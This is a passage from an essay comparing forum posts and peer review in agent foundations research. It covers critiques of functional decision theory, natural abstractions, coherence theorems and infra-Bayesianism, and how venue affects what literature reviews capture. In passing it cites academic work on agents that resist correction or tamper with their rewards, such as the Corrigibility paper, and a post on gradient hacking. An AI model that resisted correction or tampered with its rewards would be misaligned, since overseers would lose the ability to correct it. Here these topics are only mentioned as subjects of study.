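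Schwarz finds this absurd, because the man already exists and nothing he does now can change that. Under causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it will cause, he should stay childless, because 10 is better than 1. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for their theory partly because its followers do better, but in this example the living people who follow it do worse.

Defenders on LessWrong replied that having the child is the winning choice. They argued that one should judge a way of deciding by what happens to everyone who uses it. Most people whose fathers reasoned their way to childlessness were never born, so looking only at the living leaves out the families for whom that reasoning turned out worst. Schwarz's critics and supporters can agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the rational choice is the one that is best for the man in his current situation or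 the one that belongs to the best general policy.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) raised a similar objection on the forum itself. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote it after Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to explore why academic decision theorists and people in the rationality community disagreed. In his main example, a person must take one of two boxes and can see that the left box contains a bomb. The right box is safe but costs $100. A very reliable predictor put the bomb there because it expected the person to take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box anyway, because people disposed to take it save $100 and almost never find a bomb there.

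MacAskill warned readers that his post was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he was unlikely to have time to answer comments. Readers got an expert's opinion they might otherwise have missed, but the authors could not count on the back-and-forth that comes with revising a submission. A later forum essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, still refers readers to Schwarz and MacAskill for the more measured case against the theory.

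*Cheating Death in Damascus*, the paper by Ben Levinstein and Soares that *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted, defends the same theory using a puzzle philosophers already discussed. A man in Damascus learns that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow and will come for him there. He can stay or pay to travel to Aleppo. Under causal decision theory, he should flee if he expects to stay, but as soon as he expects to flee, he should stay. Under functional decision theory, he may as well stay and save the fare, because Death will be waiting wherever he goes. The acceptance shows that a leading philosophy journal would publish a case for the theory that engaged with a familiar problem, though it does not show that Schwarz was wrong about the long paper.

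### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's work on *natural abstractions* received a long forum critique. He hypothesizes that many different minds, including AI systems, will learn to describe the world with similar concepts, because the world makes certain summaries useful. If that is true, human concepts should be easier to find inside an AI system.

In *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner collected the claims of Wentworth's program, which were scattered over years of posts, and proved several of its results more formally. They argued that the theorems did not yet support several of the key claims and that the work needed more precision and more experiments.

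His "telephone theorem" illustrates the problem. A message passes along a chain of people, each of whom hears only the previous person. Information about the original message can never increase from one person to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Wentworth concluded that far along the chain, the only information left is what each person passes on perfectly. He suggested that natural abstractions consist of this surviving information.

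That conclusion falls well short of the hypothesis. If everyone in the chain repeats the message exactly, all of it survives, so the theorem does not guarantee a short summary. It also does not show that a person or a neural network would represent the surviving information. Wentworth needed further arguments for both points, and a referee asked only to check the proof might not have noticed the need for them.

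The telephone theorem appeared in 2021, well over a year before this assessment. Chan, Lang and Jenner had to reconstruct parts of the program before they could criticize it. Journal reviewers might have made Wentworth do more of that work himself, but they would probably have seen one paper at a time rather than the whole program.

### A false theorem about natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later made the program more precise with *natural latents*. A natural latent is a variable Λ that captures what two observations, X₁ and X₂, have in common. It must satisfy two conditions, at least approximately. Once you know Λ, learning one observation doesn't help you predict the other. And you can learn Λ from either observation alone.

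In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof about the condition that you can learn Λ from either observation. They replaced Λ with a new variable, Λ′, sampled from the distribution of Λ given X₁. They claimed that if Λ nearly met the condition, Λ′ would too, with an error at most a constant factor larger. About two months later Lorell reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had shown them that the claim was wrong.

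A small example shows how the claim can fail. Let X₂ record whether a machine has a rare fault and X₁ whether its alarm rings. The fault happens one time in a million. The alarm rings for every fault, and false alarms are as common as faults. Let Λ be the fault, so anyone who knows X₂ knows Λ exactly. Someone who knows only X₁ is uncertain about Λ only when the alarm rings, which happens two times in a million, and is then missing one bit. The average error is therefore two millionths of a bit.

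Λ′ now replaces Λ. When the alarm is silent, Λ′ is 0, and when it rings, a fair coin decides whether Λ′ is 0 or 1. Someone who knows X₁ has all the available information about Λ′. But someone who knows only that there is no fault will think Λ′ is very unlikely to be 1, and will be very surprised when a false alarm makes it 1. On average, also learning X₁ would give this person about ten millionths of a bit of information about Λ′, five times the original error.

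| Chance of a fault | Error with Λ (bits) | Error with Λ′ (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 20.2 × 10⁻¹² | 10 |

The ratio keeps growing as the fault gets rarer, so no fixed number can bound it. This happens because the error is measured with the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit on the penalty for an event that someone thought almost impossible. Lorell posted a new proof that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, and credited Gillen and Harwood with finding the mistake.

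Gillen and Harwood work on agent foundations themselves, and they found this error because they cared enough about the theorem to test it.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Elliott Thornley, an academic philosopher, challenged a more basic claim in his forum post *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Yudkowsky and other forum authors had long cited "coherence theorems" as a reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theorems supposedly showed that any agent that did not maximize expected utility could end up worse off than necessary by its own standards.

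Thornley argued that no theorem shows this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if it maximizes expected utility. It does not show that an agent will lose anything by violating a condition. One of the conditions, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

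Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to the same holiday with a worse hotel, but has no settled preference between either holiday and a new bicycle. It isn't exactly indifferent, because making the hotel worse doesn't make it prefer the bicycle. The usual argument is that someone can exploit this agent. It trades the original holiday for the bicycle, then trades the bicycle for the holiday with the worse hotel, and so ends up with something worse than it started with.

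Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up the better Rome holiday to get the bicycle, so it refuses the next trade. It avoids the loss, but its preferences are still incomplete and no single utility function represents them.

Wentworth had made a related point in the 2019 LessWrong post *Why Subagents?*, where he argued that a group whose members can each veto a trade may have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. Although his observation was correct and appeared on the same site, the broad claim about coherence continued to circulate for years.

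Wentworth and Lorell replied to Thornley's post by arguing that agents with incomplete preferences may still have a reason to change them. The members of a group can sometimes all expect to gain by agreeing in advance to trades that one of them would otherwise veto, and such agreements make the group's preferences more complete. This claim about what agents may come to prefer is weaker than the claim that a theorem already rules out incomplete preferences.

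### Comparing the checks

Outsiders found things that insiders had missed. An expert in online learning saw weaknesses in MIRI's proof and in its account of earlier work, and a philosopher questioned a claim that many forum users had repeated. But insiders can also find a false theorem, as Gillen and Harwood did, or question a popular assumption, as *Why Subagents?* did, though getting other insiders to notice may be harder.

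The Open Philanthropy reviewers often misunderstood the purpose of MIRI's work, and MIRI's papers were partly to blame. One adviser pointed out that *Inductive Coherence* never mentioned safety. It is less fair to say that Schwarz and MacAskill misunderstood. They knew what functional decision theory was for but rejected the standard by which its defenders judged it.

Authors corrected their text most directly when a specific step in a proof was wrong. Taylor and her co-authors revised their paper on arXiv, so its link now leads to the corrected proof. Lorell's better theorem and the critiques by Thornley and by Chan, Lang and Jenner are in separate posts. A reader who finds an older post through a search engine may not learn about them unless its author added a warning or a commenter left a link.

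We can't estimate from these cases how often either kind of checking works, because they are not a random sample. Referees' reports normally stay private. Schwarz published his because of who the authors were, and Open Philanthropy published its reviews because it expected donors to be interested. On the forums, people write about the mistakes they find but rarely about the proofs they checked and found correct, and errors that no reader has noticed go unreported.

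## What happened to infra-Bayesianism, a theory first published as forum posts?

Referees have assessed one part of infra-Bayesianism. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory on LessWrong in August 2020, and in 2025 the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) published their paper on how well an agent can do when it is unsure even of the probabilities of different outcomes. The theory's more ambitious claims, about how an agent should act when someone can predict it and how it fits into the physical world, have appeared mainly in forum posts.

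### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is meant to deal with non-realizability, which occurs when an agent's hypotheses do not include the true environment. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Kosoy illustrated the problem with an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability for every bit, so every hypothesis the agent can work with is wrong about the odd-numbered ones.

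An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd bits open by including every probability distribution in which the even bits are 0. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why a Bayesian could not just average over that set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits and has the same problem.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define an *imprecise belief* as a nonempty, closed and convex set Ψ of probability distributions. Convex means that the set includes every mixture of its members, and closed means that it includes its own boundary. The expectation of a quantity *f* under the belief is the worst-case expectation:

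E_Ψ[*f*] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[*f*]

The agent calculates the expected value of *f* under each distribution in the set and takes the lowest. Kosoy (2024) explains in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that requiring the set to be closed and convex loses no generality, because adding mixtures and boundary points never changes this minimum.

Suppose arm A of a slot machine pays out with a probability somewhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and arm B with probability 0.5. A Bayesian who thinks every value in A's range is equally likely gives A a 0.55 chance of paying out and picks it. An agent following the worst-case rule values A at 0.3 and B at 0.5, so it picks B. If A's true probability is 0.8, the worst-case agent averages 0.3 fewer payouts per pull than the Bayesian, and if it is 0.3, the Bayesian averages 0.2 fewer. A Bayesian could learn A's probability by pulling it repeatedly if the probability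 stayed the same, but not if it changed unpredictably or an opponent controlled it.

People often seem to reason in this cautious way. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people value a $100 bet on red from the unknown urn the same as a bet on black, but less than either bet on the known urn. Kosoy points out that a Bayesian's values for the two bets on one urn must add up to $100. If an agent instead believes the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6 and values each bet by its worst case, each bet on the unknown urn is worth $40, and the paradox disappears. The rule therefore describes a common human reaction, but this doesn't show that the reaction is rational.

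In a comment on *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the opening post of the LessWrong series, by Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa, a reader raised the concern that worst-case reasoning could be paralyzing, since something terrible, such as a meteor strike, might always happen. Appel replied that an agent still gives ordinary prior weights to its hypotheses and averages their worst-case values. If it gives 5% weight to a hypothesis in which the meteor may kill it whatever it does, that hypothesis lowers every action's value by the same amount and cannot affect the choice.

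The reader objected that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, would still be worth something. Appel agreed that an agent that knew the meteor might come, but had no estimate of its probability, would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. A designer therefore has to decide which dangers to give a probability, and the agent's behavior can depend heavily on that decision.

### What the forum posts added

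Statisticians and economists had used sets of probabilities for decades, under the name *imprecise probability*. Kosoy told AXRP that she had not read much about the subject when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism. The theory was new in applying such sets to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and in generalizing them.

The project began when Appel decided to turn Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" into one short post. As the two worked through the math, they found that the idea "didn't really work". Kosoy then came across a more general mathematical object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the project grew. They posted the series after five months of work.

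One reason for the generalization was that plain sets of distributions do not update properly. Diffractor and Vanessa describe an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The table gives the agent's expected reward before the toss, assuming it will say "tails" if it sees tails.

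| What it says on seeing heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails". But once the coin has landed heads, either word could earn 1 or 0, so an agent that looks only at what can still happen has no reason to keep to its plan. To do so, it needs to remember the reward that each environment would have provided on tails. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset *b*, and value *f* at λE_μ[*f*] + *b*. After heads, λ is 0.5 in both environments, while *b* is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. These values reproduce the table, so the agent still says "tails". An *infradistribution* is a set of such triples (μ, λ, *b*) that meets some further conditions.

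Kosoy and Appel also used worst-case reasoning to handle Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Kosoy and Appel represent this as two environments, one for each prediction, and add a rule that an agent who proves the prediction wrong gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. If the agent takes one box, its worst case is the environment with the correct prediction, worth $1 million, because the other environment leads to Nirvana. If it takes both, its worst case is worth $1,000. An agent that chooses the action with the best worst case therefore takes one box.

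Kosoy told AXRP that this was the first fully formal version of updateless decision theory. The opening post conceded that infinite rewards made the mathematics somewhat ugly, and that a version with ordinary rewards covered fewer problems. In a later review of the post, Appel wrote that the trick had started as a "weird hack that happens to work" but now followed naturally from the mathematics.

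In November 2021 Kosoy posted an extension called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Its agents care about which computations the universe is running, so an agent can value a stranger's happiness without ever observing it. But an agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal it. In the worst case, a program the agent dislikes is always running, whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore only want more programs to run, and could not, for example, want a suffering person's program to stop.

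In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy called this *monotonicity principle* the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework, and said that the article had not proved any bounds on an agent's losses. In later forum posts, David Matolcsi argued in 2023 that the principle counts against the theory, and Marcus Ogren presented a version of the theory without it in 2025.

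### Who could follow it

The opening post attracted a lot of attention, but readers responded much less to the mathematics. The figures below come from LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, which lists posts on the subject with the site's estimates of reading time.

| Post | Reading time (minutes) | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, August 2020 | 14 | 111 | 62 |
| *Basic Inframeasure Theory* | 29 | 41 | 20 |
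| *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* | 39 | 22 | 7 |
| Five posts of proofs | 153 in total | 8 each | 0 |
| *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, November 2021 | 42 | 115 | 24 |
| Two posts of proofs | 46 in total | 9 each | 0 |

None of the seven proof posts has any comments. Some readers may have checked proofs and commented elsewhere, including in the online chat group where the authors planned to go through the series together. But these pages show no sign that anyone outside the project read the proofs line by line. This fits the suspicion that forum readers discuss a theory's purpose more than they check its details.

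In LessWrong's annual review, one reader called the infra-Bayesianism series their favorite agent foundations work of 2020 and added, "I say this without actually understanding it." The reader liked the idea that a mind need not assign a probability to everything, and looked forward to "brave souls" digesting the material for everyone else. The reader also noted that the theory still relied on impossible computations, such as operating on every possible hypothesis. That criticism is fair, and making it doesn't require following the proofs.

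In March 2022, a job advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory received 130 points, more than either of the posts that had introduced its main ideas. A video series for beginners received 140 points that September. Between 2021 and 2023, at least six people posted their own written explanations. In 2023 John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions had also needed outside interpreters, offered $500 for an explanation in terms of game theory. Even then, a commenter on a 12,000-word rewrite said that people needed a single page on what the theory was supposed to achieve.

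Criticism was also slow to arrive. Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* appeared two and a half years after the theory's introduction. Matolcsi, the theory's most prominent critic, also helped explain it, posting a long companion piece on performance guarantees the same day and a non-technical explanation two months later.

The authors have since added a note to the top of the opening post saying that they no longer recommend the series as an introduction, because it uses obsolete notation and isn't designed for teaching. It does contain some results not covered elsewhere. They direct readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). Gelb first explains what is wrong with ordinary Bayesianism, then teaches standard reinforcement learning, and then generalizes it. She began in May 2025 and had reached Newcomb's problem by December. Her five main posts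 have between 16 and 57 points, fewer than the job advertisement, and her four posts of proofs have no comments either.

### From a thesis to a conference

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, dated May 2024, is a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, supervised by Shai Shalev-Shwartz. A *bandit* problem is a series of choices among options with unknown payoffs, like the arms of slot machines. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but switch between the beach and the cinema for reasons the city can't predict. The city has to learn the total while preparing for the worst split. Kosoy gives an algorithm for such problems and proves a bound on its regret.

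The COLT paper covers a much wider range of problems. In each of *T* rounds, an agent chooses an action, observes an outcome and earns a reward between 0 and 1. A *model* *M* assigns an imprecise belief to each action. *M* is true if the real distribution of outcomes always lies in the set that *M* assigns to the chosen action. The distribution may vary within that set from round to round and may depend on everything the agent has done before.

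Let *f*^M(*a*) be the worst-case expected reward of action *a* under *M*. Appel and Kosoy define the *regret* of an algorithm as

REG = max over environments consistent with *M* of (*T* × max_a *f*^M(*a*) − expected total reward)

Regret here is the shortfall from the most the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the model. In the example with arms A and B, that guarantee is 0.5 per round, or 500 over 1,000 rounds. An agent that always picks B has no regret, even if A would have earned 800.

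This standard is stronger than it looks, because more than one model can be true. Suppose the agent also considers a model in which A succeeds at least 70% of the time, and A really succeeds 80% of the time. Both models are then true, and the agent must earn nearly 700 to have low regret against the more optimistic one. Appel and Kosoy did not use the stricter comparison with the best action in hindsight, because Tian and others had shown in 2021 that this kind of regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

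Their main bound is for an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions, which they adapted from work by Dylan Foster and others:

REG ≤ 2*T* × dec_ε(*H*) + α(*T*, δ) + 2*T*δ, where ε = √(β(*T*, δ)/*T*)

- *H* is the collection of models the agent considers, and the bound holds for every true model in it.
- dec_ε(*H*) is the *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*. Roughly, it measures how much reward per round an agent could be missing while what it sees stays within about ε of its predictions.
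- β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, and α limits how much it overestimates its rewards.
- δ is the chance that either limit fails.

In favorable cases, the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, β grows only logarithmically and α grows like √*T*. If δ is set to 1/√*T*, total regret also grows like √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. Average regret per round shrinks about tenfold each time the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. In the long run, the agent earns almost as much per round as it could have guaranteed if it had known the true model from the start. Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse, which states that if the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can keep regret below every rate close to *T*.

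The agent gets its predictions from an imaginary betting market, an idea inspired partly by the TARK paper on logical induction. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's predictions are inaccurate, and one extra bettor profits if the predictions are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth never changes. With |*H*| models, each model's bettor starts with 1/(2|*H*|) of the total, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most 2|*H*|. This limits the total prediction error, measured by a standard squared distance between distributions, to ln(2|*H*|/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 1,000 models and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is about 12, regardless of the number of rounds.

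Appel and Kosoy use these tools to improve two earlier results. For the problem in Kosoy's thesis, regret now grows in proportion to the dimension of the model class instead of its square. They also improve Tian and others' bound for learning in episodes from *T*^(2/3) to √*T*. But the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. With ten states and two actions, it is smaller than the old one only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and adjusting for the papers' different reward scales. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can achieve √*T*.

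Appel and Kosoy announced their paper on LessWrong in April 2025 with a link to arXiv. It appears on pages 64 to 146 of the proceedings of COLT, which was held that summer. The results take up about 13 pages and most of the rest is proofs, so the referees may not have checked every step.

### What changed between the posts and the paper

The COLT referees did not check the proofs that Appel and Kosoy posted in 2020. Those proofs establish the theory's foundations, such as how to mix and update infradistributions, while the COLT paper proves regret bounds. The paper represents beliefs as ordinary sets of distributions, without scale factors or offsets. Learning happens through the market, so the paper does not need the update rule that made the posts so complicated. Its agents face separate rounds or episodes, and it does not cover all the environments discussed on the forum.

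The paper is also easier to interpret. In the posts, a character called Murphy picks the worst environment, whereas the paper's models give a set of distributions for nature to choose from after each action, and the definition of a consistent environment states exactly what nature may do. Kosoy's thesis explains that this has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game, except that the opponent is only a way to represent caution. Wentworth had offered money for an explanation like this a year earlier.

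The COLT paper is also more specific about earlier work. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel reported finding few results on reinforcement learning without realizability. In the paper, they discuss three existing approaches and explain where each falls short. The closest is the study of *robust Markov decision processes*, in which the environment can choose among several probabilities for what happens next. Most of that work assumes that the agent trains in an accurate simulation, while Appel and Kosoy want it to learn from the real world. In 2022 Kosoy told AXRP that "some paper" on two-player games was equivalent to an infra-Bayesian result, but was unsure whether the paper's algorithm was efficient. The COLT paper compares its bound with one by Tian and others, apparently from the same work.

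It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from peer review, because the referees' reports are not public and Kosoy's thesis already contained the links to imprecise probability, bandits and games. Writing for academic readers under a supervisor may have mattered more than the referees' requests.

The academic titles also replaced "infra-Bayesian" with "imprecise" and "robust", the words specialists would search for. On LessWrong, the thesis was called "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits" and the COLT paper "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory".

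### A first test with simulated agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. They used the mathematics from the forum posts, including the offsets, and cited five forum posts on the theory but not the COLT paper. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted their paper, so its review was probably light.

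To check the program, they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires. They also tried a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 at stake in the closed one. The agent took one box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

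In another experiment, one arm succeeded with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first arm and risked averaging only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

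In the most informative experiment, agents chose between an arm that paid 1 with probability 0.7 and another that paid 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm was a trap that occasionally cost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent started with an estimate of that probability. Regret in this table is how much less an agent earned than the best policy would have earned for someone who knew the true world.

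| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong estimate, but no better than one with the right estimate. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, because it kept avoiding an arm that was usually harmless.

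The Bayesian also had to be very wrong about the risk to do so badly. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had about a 1% chance of catastrophe. At that rate, a Bayesian who knew which arm gave rewards more often would still avoid that arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from one kind of overconfidence but gives up considerable reward when the danger is rare.

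Aryal and colleagues also concede that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They did not test the COLT paper's algorithm, which does much better in theory.

### What referees have checked

The table separates the parts of the theory by the kind of checking they have had.

| Part of the theory | Where it appeared | Refereeing |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case choice over a set of distributions | Older work on imprecise probability | Established before 2020 |
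| Regret bounds for repeated decisions and episodes | arXiv and COLT, 2025 | Conference |
| Earlier bounds for imprecise bandits | Thesis on arXiv, 2024 | Submitted for a degree; no refereed version known |
| Infradistributions and the update rule | LessWrong, from 2020 | None known for the proofs; workshop review of a simple implementation |
| Treatment of Newcomb's problem | LessWrong, 2020 and 2025 | None known for the general theory; workshop review of simple cases |
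| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | LessWrong, 2021 | None known |

Part of infra-Bayesianism has therefore now been peer reviewed. But the parts without refereed proofs are the ones that deal most directly with the field's own questions, such as what an agent should do when others can predict it. The regret bounds were an obvious fit for learning theory venues, because learning theorists already agree on what a good bound looks like and can compare it with earlier results. Physicalism has no such standard, so researchers would first have to persuade referees that it addresses the right question.

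Kosoy has said little in public about how she chooses venues. When asked on the AXRP podcast in 2022 how people could follow her research, she recommended the Alignment Forum and said, "I post all of my work there, more or less." This was not an argument against journals, and she has since joined a journal's editorial board. Since the interview she has used both forums and academic venues, with separate LessWrong posts announcing the thesis and the COLT paper.

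## What does the choice of venue do to readership, citation and careers?

Anyone can read a LessWrong post, but a scholar who searches an academic database for earlier work probably won't find it. Putting the work on arXiv solves much of this problem, but in 2026 arXiv made it harder for people without a university affiliation to submit a first paper. Nobody seems to have measured how many citations a refereed venue adds in agent foundations, and most claims about careers come from personal experience.

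### How readers find a work

Web of Science and Scopus are databases of papers from selected journals and conference proceedings. Scholars search them by title, abstract and keyword, and use them to see who has cited a paper. Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic writing, covers much more, including preprints.

Most journal articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that still leads to the article if the journal moves its website. arXiv assigns a DOI and its own identifier when it announces a paper. Authors cannot get either in advance or have the identifier backdated, according to arXiv's page *Availability of submissions*. The identifier therefore gives an approximate date for the result, which helps if two people claim to have found it first. Researchers can also cite a specific version of the paper.

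Researchers cite forum posts even though the posts have only a web address. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 preprint, cites a 2019 LessWrong post on "gradient hacking" and an Alignment Forum "shortform" entry, which is a brief note.

The format of a reference is only a small obstacle to cataloguing a paper. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled a bibliography of AI safety research, reported that they could create a complete entry in one click from a DOI or arXiv number, and in two or three from a paper's title. The slow parts were contacting authors and deciding how to classify each paper.

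### A literature review that left out the forums

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined which risks AI safety researchers study and which remedies they propose. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Papers also needed a word connected with building, training, running or removing a system, such as "model" or "data", which most papers on AI would have. The search returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by using citations to find work related to 11 influential papers. They then screened titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and kept 383 papers, or about one in seven.

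Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe the papers in their review as "primarily" peer-reviewed, because following citations also brought in some important preprints. For instance, they discuss *Risks from Learned Optimization* but cite the arXiv version rather than the forum posts. They did not search LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, though they acknowledge that some communities discuss AI safety mainly there and that a comprehensive review would include those forums.

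The choice of venue affects what the field appears to study. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted peer-reviewed papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data. Most agent foundations research would belong in the smallest, "undesirable behavior", which covers mathematical work on how rational agents might resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than the study of existential risk and continues older traditions of safety engineering. Their evidence shows that peer-reviewed research is broad, but it is weaker evidence about the whole field because it leaves out forums, where authors write a great deal about powerful future systems. The two researchers advise readers to interpret the findings with caution.

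A paper needed more than peer review to get into Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. The refereed short version of *Logical Induction* is called *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. That title contains no term for AI and no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so the search could find the paper only if its abstract or keywords contained both kinds of term. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include the need for safe AI. Rewriting a result for logicians may therefore gain it readers in logic but keep it out of surveys of AI safety. Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper has "robust" in its title, which would help in a similar search, but it came out too late to be included in this one.

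### Other ways of drawing the boundary

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They wanted to help donors compare organizations and give later reviewers a base to work from. The collection included only works that were motivated by the problem of making such AI safe and said something substantial about it.

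This rule favored agent foundations. In a discussion of the database, a commenter suggested that a paper on software verification would reliably qualify if MIRI wrote it, even if academics in the area took little interest. One of the compilers agreed this was possible, because MIRI would explain the connection to advanced AI, making it easier to see. The compiler admitted that such an explanation might also mislead a non-expert into thinking the connection was closer than it was.

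Mainstream machine learning research had the opposite problem. In a comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the database's compilers called papers by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks "very borderline". The compiler included them but expected to remove them the next year, reasoning that researchers would have done the same work without any concern about transformative AI. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose two papers that Hendrycks co-wrote to represent the largest category in their review. A donor who used the database and a policymaker who read the review would get very different ideas of what AI safety researchers do.

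*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that Jan Kirchner and colleagues studied alignment writing from arXiv and the forums in 2022 and found five clusters. One was theoretical writing, labelled "foundational work", which included agent foundations, natural abstractions and the study of what a training process gives a system an incentive to do. The clusters are based on how similar the texts are and don't measure how many people read or cite them.

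Both projects are now mainly of historical interest. The collection by Riedel and Deibel depended on people adding papers by hand, and a user of a website built to browse it later asked for an update because papers from the past couple of years were missing. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer database, for which a newcomer to the field had a language model summarize the papers. The aim is for an AI system with a particular problem to scan the summaries and pick out what is worth reading. If researchers come to rely on such tools, a work's chance of being read will depend partly on which sites their makers collected from.

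### Why citation counts would not settle the question

No study seems to have compared citations of agent foundations posts, preprints and refereed papers using one index on one date. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used Google Scholar citation counts, recorded on 27 January 2024, to choose two examples for each kind of risk. One of their examples of research on undesirable behavior is *Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper by Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong about whether an agent will let people correct it. A MIRI paper could therefore become one of the more prominent works in its category after only light review. However, this was the smallest category, and one paper is not enough to show what a journal would have added.

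Even a full set of citation counts would be hard to interpret. An index may combine the citations of different versions of *Logical Induction* or list them separately. Older works have had more time to collect citations. Citation habits also differ between disciplines, so a machine learning paper and a philosophy article with the same count may have had very different influence.

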